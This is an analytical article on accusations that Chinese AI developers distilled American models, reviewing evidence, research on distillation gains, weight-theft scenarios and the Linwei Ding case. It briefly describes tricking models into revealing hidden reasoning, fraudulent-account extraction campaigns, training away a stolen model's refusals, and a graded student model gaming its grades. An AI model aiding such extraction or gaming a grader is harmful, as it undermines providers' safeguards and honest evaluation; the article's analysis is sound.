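None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the accusations over K3 in July, saying they "lack any actual evidence". That objection is reasonable if the ministry meant public evidence about Fable and K3, but it is too broad if applied to all the accusations, since Anthropic had published figures and its reasons for naming the companies five months earlier.

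The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, but this does not rebut the accusations about older Claude models.

Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. An American official told Reuters that at the Chengdu meetings they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

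The ministry responded that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it qualified the Claim with "As we understand it" and gave no company, model or number. The charge is plausible because Chinese developers publish many strong models that anyone can run. It concerns a different kind of conduct, though, because a company doesn't need a fraudulent account to train on the answers of a model it has downloaded.

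There is better evidence that an American developer used a domestic rival's answers. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. His admission supports the ministry's complaint of a double standard, but it doesn't help show whether Moonshot or DeepSeek did the same.

### The accusers' interests

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that they were leading advocates of the government's investigation. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also consistently supported export restrictions, a policy its accusation supports. In the February post, Anthropic argued that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models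 and so doesn't show that the chip controls have failed.

Part of that argument, Anthropic's claim that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, is doubtful. Sending prompts to someone else's model takes very little computing power, and fine-tuning on the answers doesn't take much either. Large-scale reinforcement learning with Claude as the judge would need more chips, so the claim may hold for some uses of the answers.

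Anthropic has a further commercial interest, which Osmonbekov (2026) links to its planned share listing. Investors want to know whether rivals can cheaply reproduce what the company sells. New legal protection would reassure them, and Osmonbekov notes that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. But by making the accusation, Anthropic also publicises that its product may be cheap to copy, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate the problem.

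Other American companies have opposite interests. Nvidia sells chips to developers of all kinds, and Meta released an open-weight model in August that was trained partly by distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that defended distillation as an essential technique and opposed sweeping restrictions. According to Caixin Global, the signatories recommend targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction. They dispute how the government should respond, but don't defend the alleged campaigns.

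A court could test the accusers' evidence by ordering them to produce their records and letting the accused companies challenge those records. So far the American companies have preferred lobbying to civil lawsuits. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to sue over. The evidence hasn't been cross-examined, but the lack of lawsuits isn't a sign that it is poor, because the unclear law is a reasonable explanation.

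### What Chinese documents show

Some evidence of distillation doesn't depend on the accusers. On 17 November 2026, Reuters published a review of Chinese records, based largely on what Chinese researchers and companies had written about their own work.

In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described how they had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, write training examples that were not in Chinese. They refined and scored these examples, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found companies that build software to automate the process, and specialist workers who prepare the training material.

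Access records don't show what users did with a model's answers, but in these documents the authors say what they did with them. The documents establish that people at Alibaba, one of the six accused companies, trained Qwen models on a rival's outputs. They don't confirm Anthropic's charge, which concerns Claude, fraudulent accounts and a period a year later. The named projects were also openly published and aimed at smaller models. Researchers who expected trouble over such work would be unlikely to publish it, so covert campaigns could be more common than the documents suggest, or separate from the projects they describe.

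A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training. The Shanghai researchers who had translated answers from OpenAI's o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

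The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviewed dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026 and found closer links to the state. Some of the researchers had ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or state-owned research academies, and some papers developed ways to obscure evidence of copying. If developers have adopted such methods, a test that finds no sign of copying in a model's answers is less reassuring. But research by people with military ties doesn't show that the state directed Moonshot or DeepSeek.

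## How much of a gain can a rival's outputs explain?

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Even if it did, access records can't show how much those exchanges improved Moonshot's models. But researchers have often trained one model on another's answers and published the scores, which give some idea of how large the gain can be and what it depends on.

### What a rival's answers add at each stage

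In supervised fine-tuning, the student model learns the teacher's working methods, such as reading the relevant files before changing a program and running the tests afterwards. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters mainly at this stage and late in pre-training, when developers mix worked examples into the text.

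Worked examples can also make reinforcement learning possible on tasks that were too hard before. R1 attempted each question 16 times during this stage. Because the training favours attempts that beat the group's average, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 fail. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, this chance is 1.6 per cent. If a teacher's examples raise $p$ to 5 per cent, the chance rises to 56 per cent, and reinforcement learning can then raise $p$ further.

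*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) points out that a developer without a teacher model can have its own model make many attempts, then fine-tune it on the correct ones. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, collecting 10,000 correct solutions would take ten million attempts, so in this case a teacher mostly saves computing power. The essay notes that human experts can also write such examples, at a much higher price. Its author works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other models.

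A rival's answers probably help most in fields where the developer's own models almost never succeed. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect some problems, have a leading model solve them and fine-tune on the solutions, but it would still have a lot of work to do to bring its model close to K3's level.

During reinforcement learning, a rival's model can still grade the student's answers, as Anthropic reports Claude did for DeepSeek. But a student graded by any model may learn to earn high grades without getting better at the task. DeepSeek therefore used programs to check R1's mathematics and code. In the last stage of R1's training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used model-based grades of general helpfulness in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

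Imitation alone also works badly on long tasks, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes. Sooner or later the student makes a mistake that the teacher wouldn't have made, and faces a situation its examples don't cover. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 per cent at each step, the student has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without one, and a less than 1 per cent chance of completing 500. Since many benchmarks consist of short tasks, a distilled model can approach its teacher's scores without learning to recover from its own errors.

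### Why hidden reasoning is worth more than answers

A student model learns little from a final answer alone. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 84, the model learns to write 84 after that problem. A full solution also shows the steps that led to the answer, which the model can use on other problems.

*DistillGuard* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba taught a 7-billion-parameter one. The student solved 68.4 per cent of a set of competition problems before training. It solved 67.8 per cent after training on the teacher's answers with the reasoning included, and only 31.4 per cent after training on the same kind of answers without it. Presumably it had learned to answer at once instead of working the problem out. Even with the reasoning included, the student gained nothing in mathematics, which it was already good at.

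Reasoning that is too condensed can also be less useful. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers that were both about 59 per cent accurate, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. Using the briefer teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96 to 56.88 per cent. A small model may need intermediate steps that a better one can skip.

For these reasons, companies that sell access to closed models have started to hide their models' reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation made Google stop showing it to Gemini users. A developer that wants the reasoning has to trick the model into revealing it or ask for a reconstruction, as DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly did with Claude. A reconstruction may leave out the false starts and checks that make real reasoning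 useful for training. The number of exchanges therefore matters less than how much reasoning they contained.

### Measured gains

Early experiments suggested that copying a rival's outputs achieved very little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the models scored no higher than before fine-tuning, and sometimes lower. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed the factual errors.

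Narrow copying worked much better even then. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of one kind of factual question, a model answered such questions nearly as well as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a developer would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation data.

Base models have since improved a great deal, and DeepSeek's R1 gave developers a model whose reasoning they could read and use for training. DeepSeek itself fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on R1's output without reinforcement learning, using about 800,000 examples for the Qwen models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company found that these models did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

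In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) then ran more than 1,000 experiments to find which examples teach reasoning best. The table shows the scores of their models and two others on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond. The baseline is presumably the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they used as the student.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
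|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 14.3% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 | 29.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 51.3% | 33.2% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 million | 60.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.7% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek's own student, started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so the baseline doesn't apply to it. For the others, the gain depended heavily on the data set. Bespoke-Stratos, trained on 17,000 examples, did no better than the baseline on AIME, while OpenThinker3, trained on 1.2 million, scored more than four times the baseline on AIME and more than twice on GPQA Diamond. OpenThinker3 averaged 55.3 across 12 tests, slightly above the 51.6 and 52.9 of two models that other groups had trained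 with reinforcement learning. So a small model can get most of its reasoning ability from a teacher.

A large model may not need the teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model using reinforcement learning alone, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This wasn't a perfectly clean test, because V3's training data included some of OpenAI's answers from the web. V3's base model could also already solve some problems, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. K3 is even larger than V3, so R1-Zero is probably a better guide to K3 than the 7-billion-parameter students are.

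A more recent experiment comes closer to measuring what share of a gain came from a stronger model. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult a stronger model during reinforcement learning and then learned to repeat its successes without help. It scored 59.8 when tested without the stronger model. When the student instead trained without the stronger model and learned from its own unaided successes, it scored 52.1, which is 7.7 points lower. The students were again small, one of them with 9 billion parameters.

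### Strong models can be poor teachers

Experiments mostly contradict the common assumption that a follower would gain most by copying the best model available. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned five student models on each teacher's solutions, repeating the whole procedure three times. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers and three of the students.

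| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Qwen3-14B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 68.8 |

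Qwen3-4B-Thinking is less than a hundredth the size of R1, but two of the three student models learned at least as much from it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored almost as well as R1 but was a much worse teacher for all three. Yang and colleagues think unfamiliar patterns of reasoning are harder for student models to learn.

They also propose a way to predict which solutions will suit a student. For each token the teacher wrote, they look up the probability $p$ that the student gave it and its rank among all the tokens the student considered. They then calculate

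$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{average rank}}{\text{average of } -\log p}$$

and a lower value is better. Take a single token. If the student considered it almost certain, with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1, the ratio is 9.5, and there is little to learn. If it had a probability of 0.01 and rank 12, the ratio is 2.6. A token with a probability of 0.1 and rank 3 gives 1.3, the best of the three, because the student wouldn't normally have written it but did consider it plausible. Across the five students, the measure's average correlation with the scores after training was 0.86.

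The same thing happens when students learn to carry out tasks on a computer. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares teachers using 8,100 successful examples from each. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at solving the tasks but the worst teacher, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the worst at solving them, produced the best students at both model sizes tested. Neither the length of the examples nor visible recoveries from errors explained the result. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model but the weakest teacher. Its students scored about five percentage points below those of Z.ai's GLM 4.7 on a test of command-line work.

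These studies used plain imitation, and a company with more staff and computing power may know how to get larger gains from Claude's outputs. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand suspect that Chinese developers do. Lambert also says he doesn't know whether fine-tuning Olmo on Claude's real reasoning would make Olmo smarter.

Still, the results make it less likely that any developer depended on one closed model, because an open-weight teacher might have worked as well or better. The American developer Thinking Machines, for example, pre-trained its model Inkling itself and then started fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But an open-weight teacher may not be independent of American models. If K2.5 learned from Claude, some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 may have come from Claude too.

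### What sixteen million exchanges amount to

The total that Anthropic published in February can look tiny or enormous, depending on the comparison. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contained 3,000 tokens:

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 3{,}000 = 48 \text{ billion tokens}$$

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this would be about 0.3 per cent of a data set that size. It is also the total for three competing companies, and no single model is likely to have learned from all of it.

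For fine-tuning, the same total is very large. Lambert estimates that a fine-tuning set contains around a million prompts, while Moonshot's exchanges alone number 3.4 million. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, less than half of the 48 billion.

The assumption of 3,000 tokens per exchange may be too low. In Interconnects, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That would be 1 to 3 per cent of V3's pre-training text, and many times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thinks that many tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

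But one complete example can take dozens of exchanges, because a programming agent sends a new request after each step of a task. At 40 exchanges per task, Moonshot's 3.4 million would amount to 85,000 finished tasks, well below a million.

We couldn't calculate the gain from the number of complete examples even if we knew that number. In one experiment, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned the same student model on 31,600 of R1's answers at a time, changing only the source of the programming questions. The student's average score ranged from 21.6 to 38.8. In a mathematics experiment, doubling the number of answers from 31,600 to 63,200 raised the average only from 41.6 to 41.9. A developer that asks good questions can therefore gain more from a few answers than a careless one gains from many. The questions are usually the developer's own work, and Lambert says finding them is often the hardest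 part.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Anthropic claims that the accused companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models but gives no figure, so the phrase could mean a tenth of the progress or more than half. The White House made a more limited claim in its April memorandum, that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, objects that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

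Lambert thinks distillation still helps but accounts for a shrinking share of the result. A few years ago, fine-tuning provided most of what a model gained after pre-training, so a million good examples from a leading model could bring a follower's model close to it. Developers now get much more of the gain from reinforcement learning, where the model must learn from its own attempts.

A teacher's share of the gain can shrink while its contribution stays the same. Suppose its examples keep adding 6 points to a score while the gain from reinforcement learning grows from 4 points to 24. The teacher's share falls from 60 to 20 per cent. And if reinforcement learning couldn't have started without those examples, its 24 points depend on the teacher too.

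Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, he argues that distillation has become a bigger advantage as reinforcement learning has grown. American companies have to build tasks and ways of grading them from scratch, he writes, while Chinese companies can use the leading models as teachers. He also says it would be a mistake to attribute all of the Chinese companies' success to distillation.

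Lambert replied that companies can't afford to use a model like Fable this way. A large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, and he recalls that Thinking Machines needed 20 to 40 million for one model. If companies graded them with a rival's model, it would be "insanely expensive", slow, and perhaps no better than using their own grader.

His point about the expense may be his weakest. Stratechery lists OpenAI's Sol model at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million tokens written. If Sol graded 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each and wrote 500 tokens about each one, the bill would be about $3.5 million. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, it would be about $15.5 million. A company that can train K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, could probably pay that.

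The access records are better evidence for Lambert's view, at least up to February. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude would have covered only about a tenth of 30 million attempts, even if all had been requests for grades. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic reportedly attributed to one Alibaba campaign in September would be enough for several such runs, but nobody has said publicly how many were requests for grades.

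A developer could also get by with far fewer grades if it used them to train its own grader. DeepSeek did this for R1 with 66,000 pairs of answers, having its own V3 model judge each pair four times. At four judgments per pair, the 150,000 exchanges that Lambert dismisses would be enough for Claude to judge 37,500 pairs. But V3 could already do the job, so DeepSeek would have gained only to the extent that Claude's judgments were better.

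Lambert's view is better supported for mathematics and much of programming, where a program can check the answers and R1-Zero learned without a teacher model. Thompson's view is more plausible for work that only a good judge can assess, such as legal research, but he cites no measurements. Both men have a stake in how people see open models. Lambert builds them and opposes action against distillation, and Thompson wants American law to permit distillation.

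The two also make different comparisons. Thompson quotes the investors Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who argue that distillation could account for a small share of a Chinese model's ability but much of its lead over American open models. For example, if distillation provided 3 of the 30 points a model gained, that would be a tenth of its progress. If the model was 5 points ahead of its nearest open competitor, those 3 points would be more than half of its lead.

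### Retraining without the suspect data

Moonshot could largely settle how much of K3's gain came from the rival's answers by retraining the model without them. It would start from the last checkpoint saved before any of those answers entered the training data, then repeat the later stages with everything else unchanged. If some of the answers were in the pre-training text, it would have to repeat pre-training too.

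Removing the rival's answers from K3's training data without replacing them would exaggerate their importance, because Moonshot could have used a substitute. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) recommends comparing a teacher's data with an equal amount of alternative data, using the same training budget. For K3, the alternative might be an open-weight model's answers to the same questions.

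Suppose the previous model scored 40 and the new one scores 70. The new model scores 58 when retrained without the rival's answers, and 66 when retrained with the substitute answers. The rival's causal share of the gain is the loss that remains after substitution, which is 4 of the 30 points, or 13 per cent. Deletion alone would put that share at 12 points, or 40 per cent. Moonshot would also need to train each version several times, because a single pair of runs couldn't reliably detect a four-point difference if scores vary by about two points between runs.

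Outsiders can't do this because they have only K3's finished weights. They lack the earlier checkpoint, the training data, the reinforcement-learning tasks and a record of where each example came from. Even Moonshot's record might be incomplete if it bought data from resellers. A company that had secretly distilled Claude would also have little reason to publish the experiment, because it would have to admit the distillation. For that reason, Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, doubts that such a comparison will ever appear in a paper.

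Anthropic could run a partial version of this test if it has kept the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot. It could fine-tune one copy of an older open-weight Kimi model on Claude's answers and a second copy on another model's answers to the same questions, then compare the two. This would give a rough idea of how much Claude's answers could improve a model like Moonshot's, though it wouldn't show what Moonshot did with them. Anthropic's February post doesn't report any such test.

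## What would theft or secret cooperation look like from outside?

A developer that queries a rival's model gets only the text that the model produces. A thief or a secret partner could get much more, including the weights, the training software and records of failed experiments. Most of this would never appear in a provider's logs of customer requests.

### What a thief could do with stolen weights

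A model's weights are stored as files, which a thief with access could copy fairly quickly. K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, and a connection of one gigabit a second could transfer them in about six hours. A thief who wanted to attract less attention could send them at a hundredth of that speed and finish in 26 days. The victim's network records might show the transfer, but nobody outside the company would see it.

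What outsiders could see later depends on how the thief used the files. The simplest use is to run the model unchanged. This would give the thief many of the model's abilities without the cost of training it, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out, and without the safeguards on the commercial version. If the thief sold the model's answers under its own brand, the victim could buy some and compare them with its own model's answers. Tests of whether two services run the same model are fairly reliable. But if the thief used the model only inside an intelligence agency or to help its own programmers, outsiders would have nothing to test.

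The thief could also train the stolen model further, giving it new skills and a new name. Tests for weight reuse can detect such a copy even after a lot of extra training, but only someone with both sets of weights can run them. Publishing a modified copy would be reckless, because the victim could then run those tests. Moonshot did publish K3's weights, and Anthropic's public accusations against it are about distillation.

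A stolen model would be hardest to detect if the thief used its own computers to run it and to train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The thief would have the stolen model's exact probabilities as well as its text, could read the full reasoning that companies now hide from customers, and could run as many queries as its chips allowed. The new model would pass a test for weight reuse because none of its weights would be copied, and the victim's logs would contain none of the queries.

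Only the new model's behaviour could then reveal the theft, for example through a hidden mark that survives distillation. From outside, the theft would look like ordinary distillation with the query records missing. Strong traces of Claude in a model whose developer had apparently never queried Claude would be worth investigating. But the same pattern would appear if the developer had bought Claude's answers from a reseller or found them on the web.

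Stolen weights would also weaken the argument from release dates. A thief could take a model before its release, so Moonshot could have had more than the five weeks between Fable and K3 to learn from it. A thief could also train away the model's refusals and then collect its answers about cyberattacks. K3's poor results on cyberattack tests therefore fit theft slightly less well than they fit distillation through the ordinary service, though they also fit a developer that was simply behind.

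### Evidence that weights have been stolen

No public case confirms that a state-linked developer has used weights stolen from a leading lab. The public evidence mainly shows that such a theft is possible. According to ProtoThema's summary of a Financial Times report, two people familiar with the matter said security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at level three can withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic said that countering state-backed attackers would take more investment. These ratings are not evidence that anyone has breached either company's defences.

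There is one report of an actual theft from an AI data centre. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes an April 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. In conversations with security officials and data-centre operators, the firm learned of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The account names neither the company nor the attackers, and the stolen property could have been something other than model weights. If the account is accurate, it suggests that companies don't always publicise such thefts, so the lack of a confirmed case is only modest reassurance.

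### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

More is known about the theft of trade secrets, because one case went to trial. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he first copied the material into Apple's Notes app and turned it into PDFs.

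Ding took seven categories of documents, all about the hardware and software for training and running models, but he did not take a model's weights. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

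In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

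The evidence of a state link was much weaker, and in August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. In the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to officials. Ding did not apply to a state-sponsored talent programme until late 2023, months after the uploads, and the judge wrote that the evidence by then suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

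On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a theft this serious, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal.

The trial established much less about what anyone did with the documents. The prosecution's experts testified that Ding could use them to "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to develop. His lawyer said Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Both statements could be true, because the experts were describing what the documents made possible. A jury can convict someone of stealing trade secrets without finding that anyone built anything with them.

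The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models. Google's documents would have been useful for that kind of product, but the published accounts of the case don't show that Zhisuan used them in it, or identify any language model whose performance is due to them. The theft is certain, but its contribution to any Chinese model is unknown and may be zero.

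In a newer case that grew out of this one, the State Department imposed sanctions on 19 October 2026 on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to the incubator. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. Because of the word "or", that statement doesn't commit the department to saying that Zhisuan gained anything.

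The State Department also said that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies investing. A share register or bank records should show whether it did. The department can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so the sanctions add little tested evidence to what came out at Ding's trial. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, but that doesn't rebut the theft convictions, which still stand.

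State involvement is also hard to prove in other industries. The first American prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the Economic Espionage Act concerned a white pigment made by DuPont. The Justice Department permanently dropped the case mid-trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice*.

### Why a copied method leaves no mark

Even if a developer had used documents like Ding's, nobody could find out by examining its finished model. Training is a calculation, which we can write as

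$$W = F(W_0, D, M)$$

Here $W$ is the finished weights, $W_0$ is the random starting weights, $D$ is the data and $M$ is the method, including the architecture, the order of the training stages and settings such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. The calculation doesn't depend on where the developer learned the method. Suppose one developer finds the best settings through 30 experiments and another reads them in a stolen log. If they use the same data and starting weights, they will get the same model, apart from rounding errors, so no test of the weights could show which developer stole the settings.

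Outsiders can see part of a developer's method in an open-weight model, particularly the architecture. A rival might recognise an unusual detail from its own unpublished design. But competing teams often settle on similar designs, and outsiders can't read the training data or failed experiments from the weights, though a lab would want to protect those at least as much.

Stolen knowledge about supercomputers is even harder to detect by examining the model. Suppose copied software lets a developer use 40 per cent of its chips' maximum speed instead of 30 per cent. It can then do a third more computation in the same time, and its model will look exactly like one from a developer with a third more chips. The developer might report a surprisingly low cost, but so might a developer that had written better software itself.

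An investigator would therefore need the developer's internal records. A team that worked out a method itself should have dated code, results from failed ideas and messages in which people argued about what to try next. A team that copied the method might have only the final version. The source company's records can also help, as Google's did in Ding's case by connecting the documents to his uploads.

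### What DeepSeek's researchers learned, and where

Knowledge also moves between developers lawfully, through hiring and published research, and it can improve a model just as much. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and published influential research on language models with colleagues at Google. Ding, unlike an ordinary recruit, took the documents with him.

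If a developer's staff had mostly come from a rival lab, hiring might explain its rapid progress. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) investigated this for DeepSeek. They used OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, to trace where each person named on the company's first five research papers had studied or worked. Their June 2026 update, published by the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, added two more papers.

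| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any affiliation in the United States | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people in the first study with American affiliations, 31 had them for only one year and nine for five years or more. The institutions were mainly universities. The list includes one affiliation with Google and none with OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

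The 31 people who worked on all five papers were more international. Of the 28 whose affiliations were in the catalogue, half had spent time outside China, including eight with ties to the United States. So foreign training may have mattered more to DeepSeek's central team than the overall percentages suggest.

Zegart and Johnston also question the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced researchers. They compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people listed in a document OpenAI published about o1. The median DeepSeek author had fewer citations than the median at OpenAI (249 compared with 338) but more repeatedly cited papers. OpenAI's average citation count was four times as high as DeepSeek's because a few of its employees had very many citations.

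The catalogue sometimes appears to merge the records of people who share a name. Its American affiliations for DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, where so many language-model researchers are unlikely to have worked. Such mergers tend to add foreign affiliations that the DeepSeek author never had, so the true proportion trained only in China could be higher than 55 per cent. But the catalogue can also miss foreign experience. It would not show that someone had worked at OpenAI if they published nothing there, and it might count a job at an American company's laboratory in Beijing as Chinese. The author lists also include some people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance. DeepSeek listed 148 of V3's authors under research and engineering.

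These problems are too small to overturn the main finding, that DeepSeek recruited most of its people from Chinese universities and research institutes. It had enough home-grown skill that we can explain its success without a group of defectors from an American lab. The study can't show whether DeepSeek trained its models on a rival's answers, since a talented team can distil too. It also covers only DeepSeek, so we can infer little from it about Moonshot.

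### Why secret help is harder to detect than theft

When somebody steals from a lab, the lab has the records and a reason to search them. Google could show a court what Ding had uploaded and when. If Google had decided to give Zhisuan the same documents, the transfer would have been authorised and set off no alarm. Only the two companies would have complete records, and both might have reasons to keep quiet. The lab that helped might have broken export rules or misled its investors, and the recipient could no longer claim to have built its model alone if the help became known.

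The same problem applies to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic looks for distillation by searching for suspicious accounts, but it would have no reason to report an account it had set up for a partner. It would also be impossible to tell from the finished model whether the other model's owner had agreed.

Evidence of secret cooperation would therefore have to come from the relationship between the companies.

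| Evidence | What it could show | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | An agreement to supply code, data or special access | A normal licence or customer agreement |
| Payments | Money, shares or computing credits given in return for help | An investment, or a bill for services |
| Shared staff | One lab's engineers working on the other's model | Hiring, or joint academic research |
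| Shared computing | Both labs using the same chips or stored files | The same cloud company serving both |
| Insiders | What the help consisted of and who approved it | A grievance, or knowledge at second hand |

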